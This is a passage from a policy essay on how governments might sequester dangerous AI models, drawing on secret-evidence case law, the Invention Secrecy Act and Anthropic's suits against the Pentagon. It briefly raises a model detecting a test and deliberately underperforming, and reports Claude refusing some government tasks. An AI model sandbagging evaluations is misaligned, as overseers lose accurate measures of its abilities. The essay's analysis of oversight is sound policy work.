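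Kirkpatrick asked to read the documents in private and decide for himself whether they could be withheld. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded the widows a total of $225,000. An appeal court upheld the award, and Judge Albert Maris warned that if officials alone could decide what to withhold, they might soon withhold records merely because they were embarrassing.

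The Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the head of the department must formally claim secrecy after personally considering the matter. The judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. A judge should look harder at the claim when the other side badly needs the evidence, but "even the most compelling necessity" cannot defeat it once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. If the circumstances already show such a danger, the judge should not insist on an examination of the document, "even by the judge alone, in chambers".

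The justices upheld the claim without reading the report. They doubted that the widows needed it, because the widows could have questioned the survivors. The widows then settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father was one of the dead engineers, came across it through a website that sold old accident reports. The report described an engine fire, errors by the crew, and the absence of heat shields that the Air Force had ordered for B-29s to reduce the risk of fire. The investigators had concluded that the plane was not safe to fly. The report contained very little about the secret equipment, but much that would have helped the widows prove negligence.

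The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived them. The Supreme Court refused their petition in 2003. A federal judge dismissed a new lawsuit in 2004, partly because technical details of the B-29 might have been useful to an enemy in 1950. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2005, in *Herring v. United States*. It required proof of deliberate fraud on the court, and held that the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as a claim that the report would reveal how the B-29 worked, which was not false. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2006, and it still applies the 1953 rules.

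The judges in 2005 were deciding whether the Air Force had committed fraud, and an honest claim of secrecy can still be exaggerated. One case can't establish how often officials exaggerate, but this one is strong evidence against relying on public rules alone. The Court published clear conditions for a secrecy claim, then let the Air Force's claim succeed without anyone outside the executive branch reading the report. Kirkpatrick had offered to read it in 1950, and the families waited another 50 years to learn what it contained.

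### When the custodian wants the model

The government may also want to use what it sequesters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The memorandum does not mention seizing models from unwilling companies, and the agencies have good reasons to want these models. But an agency that needs the most advanced models should not decide which ones are too dangerous for their owners to keep.

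The decision rule shows how the prospect of having the model to itself would distort an agency's judgement. In the invented case, sequestration cost $18 billion more than a pause, and was worth it only if the finding had more than a 3.6% chance of being right. If an agency values sole possession of the model at $15 billion, the extra cost looks like only $3 billion, and its threshold falls to 0.6%. If it values sole possession at more than $18 billion, it gains from the order even when it is certain that the model is harmless.

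The conflict would be worse if the government ran its own AI project, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario, because the laboratory would then be a direct competitor. Officials could sequester the laboratory's work as too dangerous and pass its best methods to their own engineers.

A ban on use should stop the custodian not only from running the model but also from training it further, using its answers to train another model, or giving its code to contractors and allied governments. Research notes are the hardest to police, because an official who has read about a better training method can't forget it. The simplest precaution is to keep anyone who has read the notes off government AI projects for a few years.

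The exceptions for defensive and safety work could undo the ban, because an intelligence agency can describe almost any use as defensive. Someone outside the agency should approve each exception. A government at war might well break the ban anyway, but if outside institutions hold shares of the key, it could not do so without their knowledge, which is probably as much as any legal safeguard can achieve.

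### Separating the roles

If one agency evaluates the model, decides what to do with it and holds it afterwards, no other institution checks its mistakes or selfish motives. Evaluators may not want to admit a test was faulty, the official who signed the order may not want to look foolish, and a custodian that uses the model has a reason to keep it. If separate institutions do these jobs, each has less to gain from the others' mistakes.

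Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar division inside a state-run AI project. The team estimating the risk of catastrophe would be separate from the people managing it, and Congress would empower a board of technical experts to approve or block major steps. She also wants a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not just record them, with a representative to argue the case for staff who want to stay anonymous. An evaluator who thinks a finding rests on a faulty test should have the same protection, especially since nobody outside will read the file.

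Splitting the roles could slow an urgent decision, though perhaps not by much. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959 and sent warnings to all recipients at once. In its first year, it cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Evaluators could likewise send an alarming finding to the deciding official, the outside reviewers and congressional leaders at once, which would also stop the official from suppressing it.

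Outside reviewers with security clearances would read the secret evidence, which no judge did in *Reynolds*. They should see the raw test results as well as the summary, and the official who gives the order should not choose the reviewers. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Reviewers of a sequestration order would need to be more independent of the government than these auditors, since the same department gave the June order.

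Even a reviewer with a fixed term depends on the government for a security clearance. American courts have left decisions about clearances largely to the executive branch, so a president could get rid of an awkward reviewer by withdrawing the reviewer's clearance.

Officials should be required to notify members of Congress, partly because members don't need clearances. US law already requires the president to report covert operations to the intelligence committees, but lets the president tell only eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. Such limited notice can be nearly useless. In July 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate it without consulting staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had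 objected, and the public learned of the programme more than two years later. Notice of a sequestration order should therefore go to cleared technical staff as well as politicians.

The last safeguard is a public statement that the order exists. It should give the legal basis, the broad type of harm, the office that decided, the next renewal date, and whether the outside reviewers agreed. If any disagreed, it should include how many, even if it cannot give their reasons. A short delay in publishing the statement might be reasonable while officials search for stray copies.

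### The executive order of June 2026

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up the classified testing process but has few of these safeguards. Several departments, one of them acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), develop the tests and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director also makes each designation and must consult other officials, but they all work for the executive branch. The order does not require notice to Congress and creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

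Developers may never see the standard that officials apply to them. The government might never publish the benchmarks (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*), and the order itself does not define "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service.

The order requires protections for models that companies hand over, including limits on their use, but it leaves the details to the agencies. The limits on use matter because the NSA spies on foreign computer networks, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would be valuable for that work. The Congressional Research Service says that federal systems could become a target for attackers if they collect sensitive details about models.

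This degree of secrecy is tolerable for the scheme as it stands because participation is voluntary and the main consequence of a designation is that the government asks for access to the model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Developers would have far too little protection if officials later used the same secret threshold to decide whose work to sequester.

A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the NSA's role in both helping to set the standard and applying it. Because the agency does both, nobody outside can catch its errors, and it might delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Developers may also stop volunteering if they can't examine the tests or check that every company gets the same treatment.

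The memo suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, test the models instead. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and developers do not pay them. They would report that a model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined", and the NSA's director would still make the decision. An "undetermined" result would let evaluators admit that they don't know, without implying that the model is dangerous.

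The Federation of American Scientists roughly estimates that about 15 to 30 evaluations a year would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even the highest figure is less than 0.4% of the $20 billion that one sequestration order costs in the invented case. Checking a finding of catastrophic risk would take more work than a routine test, but cost is not a good reason to forgo a second opinion.

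The proposal would be better at catching technical mistakes than bad motives. The Defense Department sponsors all four centres the memo names, and the NSA is part of that department. The memo concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated". For sequestration, at least one reviewer should come from outside the defence establishment, and the director should have to give Congress written reasons for overruling a reviewer.

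### The testing centre's silence

The government's civilian AI testing centre could have provided some of this independence, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 8 November 2026). They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. According to the same story, the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre's director lost his job in April within days of starting.

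The centre's silence began well before November. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reprints a Wall Street Journal article from the week after the president signed the executive order. Unnamed sources told the Journal that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had instructed the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. A White House spokeswoman responded by praising Cairncross and saying that the administration was working closely together, but the article does not quote her denying the instruction.

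If the sources are right, officials chose the silence, and it was not just a result of the centre's staff shortages. The centre continued to test models internally, so the government was still collecting evidence that outsiders could no longer check. The restriction was supposed to be temporary. The order gave agencies until 1 August to develop the classified tests, but more than three months later the centre was still not publishing.

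Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but a centre that reports to the White House cannot act as an independent check on its orders, however good the centre's tests are. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone has changed a finding, although outsiders would find it difficult to notice a change if the findings were not published.

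### Who should decide

The safeguards described so far assume that a government gives the order. A developer could also decide to lock away its own work, or states could give the decision to an international body.

| Decider | Main advantage | Main reason for distrust | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and its copies best | Loses money by locking it away | Itself and its staff |
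| Government | Answers to voters, the legislature and courts | May want the model for itself | Companies under its laws |
| International body | Can check a government's motives | Depends on states for intelligence and enforcement | States that have joined |

A developer that locks up its own model takes nobody else's property, so it owes the public fewer reasons than a government would. But when it decides not to lock up a model, the public bears a risk that it had no part in accepting, and only the company has seen the evidence behind the decision. Developers are well placed to order the first freeze because they can act within minutes, but their decision to lift it needs an outside check.

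An international body could be a useful check on a government's secret evidence. In early 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency copies of letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Within weeks the agency found that the letters were not authentic, and it told the UN Security Council so on 7 March. The United States and its allies still invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

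In 2009 the same agency complained that states which had supplied intelligence about Iran's suspected weapons work were restricting what it could show the country, which made it harder to get answers from Iran. An international AI body would probably face the same restrictions, and governments might be even less willing to share the details of a model that rival members could copy.

No international body currently has the power to order sequestration, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has little political support. So national governments are the best available bodies to decide on any order lasting more than a few weeks, provided that a statute sets the rules and outsiders read the evidence. To convince foreign states of its finding, a government could invite a few of their experts to examine the test results without giving them the weights.

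## How those affected could contest secret evidence

Outside reviewers can catch some mistakes in the government's secret evidence, but they may not know where to look. The laboratory has the strongest reason to find a mistake, but it can't rebut a finding it isn't allowed to read. Showing the laboratory the evidence could be risky, because its staff might leak a method of attack or tune their next model to pass the government's tests.

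Courts have dealt with secret evidence for decades in cases about terrorism suspects, foreign investors and frozen bank accounts. AI cases are unusual because the laboratory often knows its model better than the government does. Its engineers have tested the model many times and might recognise a faulty evaluation from a few lines of a transcript. They would already know much of what a finding contains, so officials could show them that part at little risk. Showing them the test questions or reports from spies would be riskier.

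Sequestration makes it much harder for the affected engineers to contest secret evidence. Once a custodian has the checkpoints and logs, the engineers can't repeat a test to show that the government was wrong. A fair procedure would have to give them copies of their old test results, and probably supervised access to the sequestered model.

### Answering the unclassified evidence

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a US Navy site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases, halted construction. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

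Ralls sued and won on appeal. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the order had deprived the company of its property without due process of law. Under the ruling, officials must tell the owner what they intend to do, hand over the unclassified evidence they rely on, and let the owner rebut it before the final decision. The court did not require them to disclose classified evidence, and it could not review the president's conclusion that the purchase threatened national security. The two sides settled in 2015, so no court tested the evidence.

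The same court applied this rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon had listed Hesai as a Chinese military company in January 2024 without warning or a hearing (Todd 2026, *Litigators of the Week*). A lower court had held that any unfairness was harmless, but the appeal judges refused to presume that a chance to reply would have made no difference.

Officials can act before a hearing in an emergency, for example when a suspected terrorist group might otherwise move its money. Model weights are even easier to move than money, so a laboratory would probably have to wait until after the initial freeze to reply. That does not justify denying it a reply before the order becomes indefinite.

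The main weakness of the *Ralls* rule is that the owner gets almost nothing when nearly all the evidence is classified. Winning a challenge may also change little. According to a later opinion on FindLaw, the D.C. Circuit found in 2001 that the State Department had treated two Iranian opposition groups unfairly, but left them on the terrorist list while the department reconsidered.

### A gist of the secret case

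European law goes further by requiring, in some cases, a gist, which is an unclassified summary of the secret evidence detailed enough for the person affected to answer it. The rule comes from *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), which concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Britain could not deport them, so it held them without charge and with no end date. They could not read the secret evidence, but a lawyer with a security clearance could read it and argue for them.

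The European Court of Human Rights held that each detainee had to know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to the lawyer who could see the secret evidence. Officials could keep their sources and many details secret, but they had to give the detainee more than general assertions if the decision depended mainly on secret evidence.

The court found that five of nine detainees had received enough detail, such as the dates and places of alleged meetings, but the other four had not. For two of those four, officials had disclosed evidence about raising or moving money but withheld the evidence linking the money to terrorism, which was the part they most needed to answer. A finding about AI could have the same gap if an agency disclosed a model's high score on a hacking test but not why the agency expected a catastrophe to follow.

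Later in 2009 Britain's highest court applied the disclosure rule to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects. The government withdrew some orders rather than disclose more. Withdrawing a sequestration order would mean returning a model that officials believe is dangerous, so they would resist disclosure much more strongly. A statute could give the judge another option, such as leaving the model with the laboratory under a ban on copying it.

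A company might not always be entitled to a gist of the secret evidence against it. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court did not require one for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. But in 2010 the Court of Appeal had required one for Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that Britain had cut off from the UK's financial markets. An order that could close a laboratory seems closer to the bank's case.

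The United States has no general gist rule. The nearest equivalent comes from the federal appeals court that covers California, where most of the leading American AI laboratories have their headquarters. In a 2012 case about an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, the court held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. The charity still lost, because the court found that these steps would not have changed the result.

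### Special advocates in closed hearings

In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a Sikh activist facing deportation from Britain had no effective way to challenge the secret case against him. Britain introduced special advocates, the security-cleared lawyers in the *A and Others* case, the following year. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended closed hearings to most civil cases, so a laboratory suing over a British sequestration order would probably face one.

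The government first asks a judge for permission to use secret material. The judge must be satisfied that disclosure would damage national security and that a closed hearing is in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice. The Attorney General then appoints a special advocate, who can talk freely to the laboratory and its lawyers before reading the secret material but needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them afterwards. The advocate argues for more disclosure, then cross-examines the government's witnesses in a hearing the laboratory cannot attend.

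Closed hearings in ordinary civil cases are rare. The government reported five applications in the first year of the 2013 Act and roughly a dozen a year for the next few years. These figures exclude immigration appeals and other cases with their own rules.

In 2011, 57 special advocates told the government that closed hearings were "inherently unfair". They complained that they could not take instructions once they knew the secret case, and in practice had no way to call expert witnesses. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who reviewed the first five years of the 2013 Act, was more favourable but wanted better support for the advocates. Without expert witnesses, an advocate could hardly challenge an AI evaluation.

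Bank Mellat's case also gives reason to doubt that closed evidence is always as important as officials claim. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held its first closed session because the government insisted that the judges read a secret judgment. They then said that nothing in it had affected their reasoning, and ruled for the bank.

American courts have sometimes let a party's own lawyers see most of the secret evidence. Lawyers for Abdulsalam al-Hela, a Yemeni held at Guantánamo Bay, read most of the classified material in his case under a protective order (D.C. Circuit, 2020). The government could withhold the most sensitive items only after the judge had examined them in private. For a laboratory, this arrangement is better than a special advocate in one respect, because its own lawyers already know the case, but they still couldn't show classified transcripts to engineers without clearances.

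### The Kadi cases and the UN Ombudsperson

In 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of al-Qaeda's supporters, and the European Union froze his assets without showing him any evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down the freeze but left it in force for three months so that officials could correct the procedure. They sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze.

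The Court of Justice ruled for Kadi again in 2013. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a "sufficiently solid factual basis". If the person disputes a reason, officials have to produce evidence for it. The judges can read confidential evidence and decide whether secrecy is justified, but they must disregard any evidence that officials withhold from them. In Kadi's case, one reason was too vague and officials had provided no evidence for the others.

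By then the UN had removed him from the list. In 2009 the Security Council had created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal. The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments and about two more discussing it with the person concerned before making a recommendation. If that recommendation is for removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the Security Council.

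Roughly three in four of the first 80 or so completed cases ended in removal. This suggests that many secret listings were mistaken or outdated, though not necessarily three-quarters of the whole list, since people with good cases are more likely to apply.

The Ombudsperson has to negotiate access to confidential material country by country. An equivalent for AI would need a legal right to see everything in the file, including the test transcripts.

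### The invented case under each procedure

Suppose the secret file on the invented laboratory gives two reasons for sequestering its work. The evaluators report that the model took control of a simulated power grid in 12 of 20 attempts. An informant reports that a hostile state has recruited one of the laboratory's employees to steal the weights. However, the evaluators mistakenly left an administrator's password in a file that the model could read, and the model used it in nine of its 12 successes.

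| Procedure | What the laboratory learns | What it can challenge | What it cannot challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified evidence only | The legal basis and the unclassified papers | The official's authority and the estimated cost | Both secret reasons |
| Gist | The kind of test, the version tested and the fear of theft by an insider | Whether the result fits its own tests, and how secure its network is | The transcripts and the informant's reliability |
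| Special advocate | Nothing beyond the gist | Both reasons, through the advocate | Errors that only an engineer would notice |
| Full judicial review | Whatever the judge thinks is safe to disclose | Whether evidence supports each reason | An order that one sound reason can support |

From the unclassified papers alone, the laboratory would not learn that the test concerned power grids. A gist would let its engineers list common errors in such tests, including stray passwords, and give the list to the special advocate before the closed hearing. The advocate could then search the transcripts for those errors. Exposing the mistake would probably require both the gist and the advocate.

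Full judicial review might expose the mistake and still leave the order in place. Under the 2013 ruling, a judge could uphold a listing if one of the reasons for it was well supported, and the informant's report might be enough. For sequestration, the judge should also ask whether the remaining reason justifies the same measure. Fear that an employee might steal the weights could justify moving them to a safer building, but it hardly justifies sealing $1 billion of accelerators.

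### The TikTok ruling of January 2025

The US Supreme Court avoided the problem of secret evidence when it last had the chance to address it. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it, partly because China might collect data on the app's 170 million American users. The government gave the courts classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see.

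On 17 January 2025 the justices unanimously upheld the law, basing their decision on the public record and not the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

The Supreme Court could uphold the TikTok law without relying on classified evidence because Congress had debated the law in public and TikTok's ownership was no secret. If the whole case for sequestration were classified, a judge who refused to consider secret evidence would have no basis for upholding the order. The TikTok ruling gives the government a good reason to make as much of its case public as it can, but it doesn't settle how judges may use the evidence that stays secret.

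### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon show how much a company can achieve when it can read the case against it. In early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. He acted under two statutes, and the company had to challenge his use of each in a different court.

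Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, decided *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) in the company's favour on 27 August. The government's rationale came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the company's contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Anthropic replied with sworn statements from its chief science officer and the head of its government business. They said that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that the model does not change by itself, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version first. The government produced no contrary evidence and stopped relying on the claim. Lin concluded that the memo rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected this misunderstanding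 if officials had shared their concerns in advance.

Anthropic could answer the memo only because the government had filed the whole record publicly. If the memo had been classified, the company might never have learned that officials believed it had a remote off-switch, and a special advocate with no technical training might have found the idea plausible. Lin's ruling is therefore strong evidence that disclosure is valuable, but she did not have to decide how to handle secret evidence.

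The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute on 25 September, by two to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. He noted that Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". He also held that the Pentagon had treated Anthropic fairly by promptly giving it the reasons and a chance to contest them, although after the exclusion.

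*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Lin had found that the same worry about updates did not justify acting without a hearing, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

Differences between the statutes explain some of the disagreement. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The law in the other case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held this to include openly training a model to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. A sequestration statute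 with an equally broad definition could leave a laboratory little to contest. If the government had to show only that a model "could" cause a catastrophe, proving that a catastrophe was very unlikely would not help the laboratory.

The second designation was still in force in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's permanent injunction against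 the other designation had drawn no further action by mid-October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

### What a judge can assess

Lin could find most of the faults in the government's case without knowing anything about machine learning. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government's main argument changed between two sworn statements a week apart. Officials claimed that no milder measure would work but recorded no discussion of any. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

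A judge could check a secret finding about AI in the same way. The file should show which version the evaluators tested, whether a second team independently confirmed the result, and why officials rejected a pause. A judge can also notice when the reasons officials give change.

Judges are much less able to decide what a test result means. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. They took this as a reason to defer to the Pentagon. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If opacity alone justified an order, officials could sequester any laboratory's work.

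### Running the evaluation again

A judge who cannot interpret a test could have an expert repeat it. American federal judges can already appoint their own expert witnesses, although the executive branch would have to give the expert a security clearance. The custodian's hashes would prove that the model was the one the government had tested, and the laboratory could not have tuned it since.

The expert should first ask both sides, separately if necessary, what could have gone wrong with the original test. The judge would set the number of attempts and the definition of success before the new test, so that neither side could change them after seeing the results. The expert would read the original transcripts, correct any faults in the test and run it again on the custodian's sealed machines. The judge would get the full report, and the laboratory would get a summary of the result and of any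 mistake.

In the invented case, the expert would remove the password. Suppose the model then succeeds in three of 20 attempts instead of 12. The laboratory was right about the mistake but might still lose, because if each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success, somebody who can try 20 times has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

Twenty attempts are also too few to clear the model. If its true success rate were 5%, it would fail all 20 about 36% of the time. The expert would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. An automated test could easily run that many attempts, but anyone running the model has to guard the weights while they are in memory. The model might also detect the test and perform below its ability.

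Repeating the test should be compulsory before any indefinite order, unless the test itself would be too dangerous. One could object that judges should not second-guess evaluators on national security, and that a single expert may be no better than the government's. An expert who disagrees with the evaluators will not always be right, but repeating the test is the most direct way to find out whether an order rests on a stray password. The special advocate should also have an engineer with security clearance, since the court's expert works for the judge.

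Experts cannot test the informant's report by replicating it. The laboratory could still respond to that part of the case, without learning the informant's name, by letting outside specialists inspect its security and vet the staff who handle the model weights. If the specialists were satisfied, the judge could return the accelerators even if the report about the thief were true.

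## How an order would be reviewed and ended

A fair hearing can establish whether an order was justified when officials gave it, but not whether it will still be justified five years later. By then other laboratories may have built an equally capable model, or engineers may have found a way to run the sequestered one safely. Somebody therefore has to review the order again, and the law has to specify what happens if nobody does. The order could continue until an official ends it, or it could have a sunset date, on which it lapses unless somebody renews it.

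### Whether an order should continue or lapse

The argument for letting an order continue is that officials can return a harmless model when they discover they were wrong to keep it, but they can't undo the release of a dangerous one. People may copy the weights, and no later order can recover every copy. With a sunset clause, a clerk could also release a model accidentally by missing a deadline.

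This is right about releasing weights but too optimistic about returning them, since chips lose value and staff leave in the meantime. Even a short order can do lasting damage. David Pelton Moore, an American inventor, had interested the United Mine Workers in financing production of his rubber-based explosive. In March 1956 the patent office forbade him to disclose the details to anyone new, and the ban lasted just over a year. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Moore testified that the ban "totally ended" the union's interest. He was suing the government over its alleged use of the invention, so he had reason to stress his losses, but few investors would wait for a product that its inventor is forbidden to describe.

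The benefit of a lock also shrinks. In the invented case, sequestration costs $20 billion and removes half of a possible $10 trillion harm. Suppose that the cost is $4 billion a year for five years, and that each year of custody removes half as much risk as the year before, starting at 25%. Officials can then work out how likely the finding must be to justify each further year:

| Year of custody | Share of the original risk removed that year | Worthwhile if the finding is at least this likely to be right | The same, if a correct finding leads to harm only one time in ten |
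|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 0.64% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 26% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 5.1% | 51% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 10% | never |
| 10 | 0.05% | 82% | never |
| 11 | 0.02% | never | never |

The yearly cost of an order would probably fall over time. Once the chips are obsolete and the company has closed, continuing the order costs little more than guards and storage, which even a slight suspicion of catastrophic risk would justify. By then, nobody may be left to ask for the material back. The decision on whether to release it therefore has to come early, while release is still worth something to the owner.

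A sunset clause doesn't have to risk an accidental release. When an order lapses, the weights could go back to the laboratory under a ban on copying or publishing them, and officials could tighten the restrictions again if the lapse was a mistake. This answers most of the case for orders that continue by default. A harder problem is that officials may renew an order every year without thinking about it.

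### The Invention Secrecy Act

The United States has decades of experience with yearly renewal under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the law later used against Moore. Patent examiners look for inventions whose publication might harm national security and show them to defence agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. When the government has a property interest in the invention, a finding that publication "might" be detrimental is enough, according to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Act's standard is less demanding than the one for classifying information.

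An inventor who knowingly breaks a secrecy order can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to two years, and may lose any claim to compensation. But inventors keep their notes and prototypes, so a secrecy order is much milder than sequestration.

An order can last no more than a year at a time. The patent office's Commissioner must renew it if the agency that asked for it reports an "affirmative determination" that the national interest still requires secrecy, so the agency reviews its own decision.

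The Act also has an exception for emergencies. An order in force during a national emergency declared by the president continues until six months after the emergency ends, and one in force during a war continues until a year after the fighting stops. The emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 did not formally end until September 1978, so agencies had no duty to review any secrecy order until six months later, in March 1979.

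When agencies finally had to review their orders, they renewed 3,300. The House Committee on Government Operations put the number in force over the previous two decades at between 4,100 and 5,100. The review therefore probably ended between a fifth and a third of them, evidently because nobody wanted to defend them, although agencies may have lifted some shortly before it began.

The Act still contains the emergency exception, which suspends yearly review during a national emergency. Presidents have kept at least one national emergency in force since 1979, but USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) still describes the office's orders as lasting one year. A sequestration statute should leave out any such exception. A president who believed a finding of catastrophic risk would very likely declare an emergency, which would stop the yearly review when it was most needed.

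Inventors have had little success in ending orders themselves. They must first petition the US Patent and Trademark Office, which forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. If the agency refuses, they can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and agencies lifted all three orders before the secretary ruled. The patent office now expects about five petitions a year to lift an order, and about 20 to change one or to allow some disclosure.

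A court challenge can end in the same way. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued in 2014 over a secrecy order requested by the Air Force, arguing that it violated their rights to free speech and property. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the court dismissed the constitutional claim because the government had already lifted its orders, which put the harm in the past. The government later paid the inventors $63,000 to settle. Lifting a disputed order helps the person who sued but leaves no ruling that others under similar orders could rely on.

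Publicity worked faster for George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order, requested by the National Security Agency, on a device for protecting computers. The order gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Newspapers across the country reported the story, and the order had been lifted by mid-June. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later called it a well-meaning attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed, and said that a middle-level employee had been able to make the decision. A laboratory facing a classified finding would find it harder to win over the press, because it could not explain what the government had got wrong.

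The Act's right to compensation has also been weak in practice. An inventor can claim compensation once the patent office says it would grant a patent if not for the order. Under the U.S. Code, if the two sides cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The House Committee on Government Operations counted only 29 claims to the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980, although the armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders since 1940. The department denied ten of them and settled eight. Defence agencies maintained that an inventor suffered no loss if the government was the only intended customer and did not use the invention.

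Two practices that the committee found in 1980 would be especially harmful in a sequestration scheme. Any one of the armed services could ask for an order, but the patent office could lift it only if all three agreed. The Defense Department also had two applications so secret that even examiners with security clearances could not read them, and the orders on those applications were renewed without review. A finding of catastrophic risk would probably get the same treatment unless a statute prevented it.

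### What the renewal figures show

The patent office's recent figures appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table that ends with fiscal 2024, the year to 30 September 2024:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at the end of the year | Share of orders in force at the start that agencies ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 0.14% |
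| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 0% |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 0.10% |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 0.45% |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0.65% |

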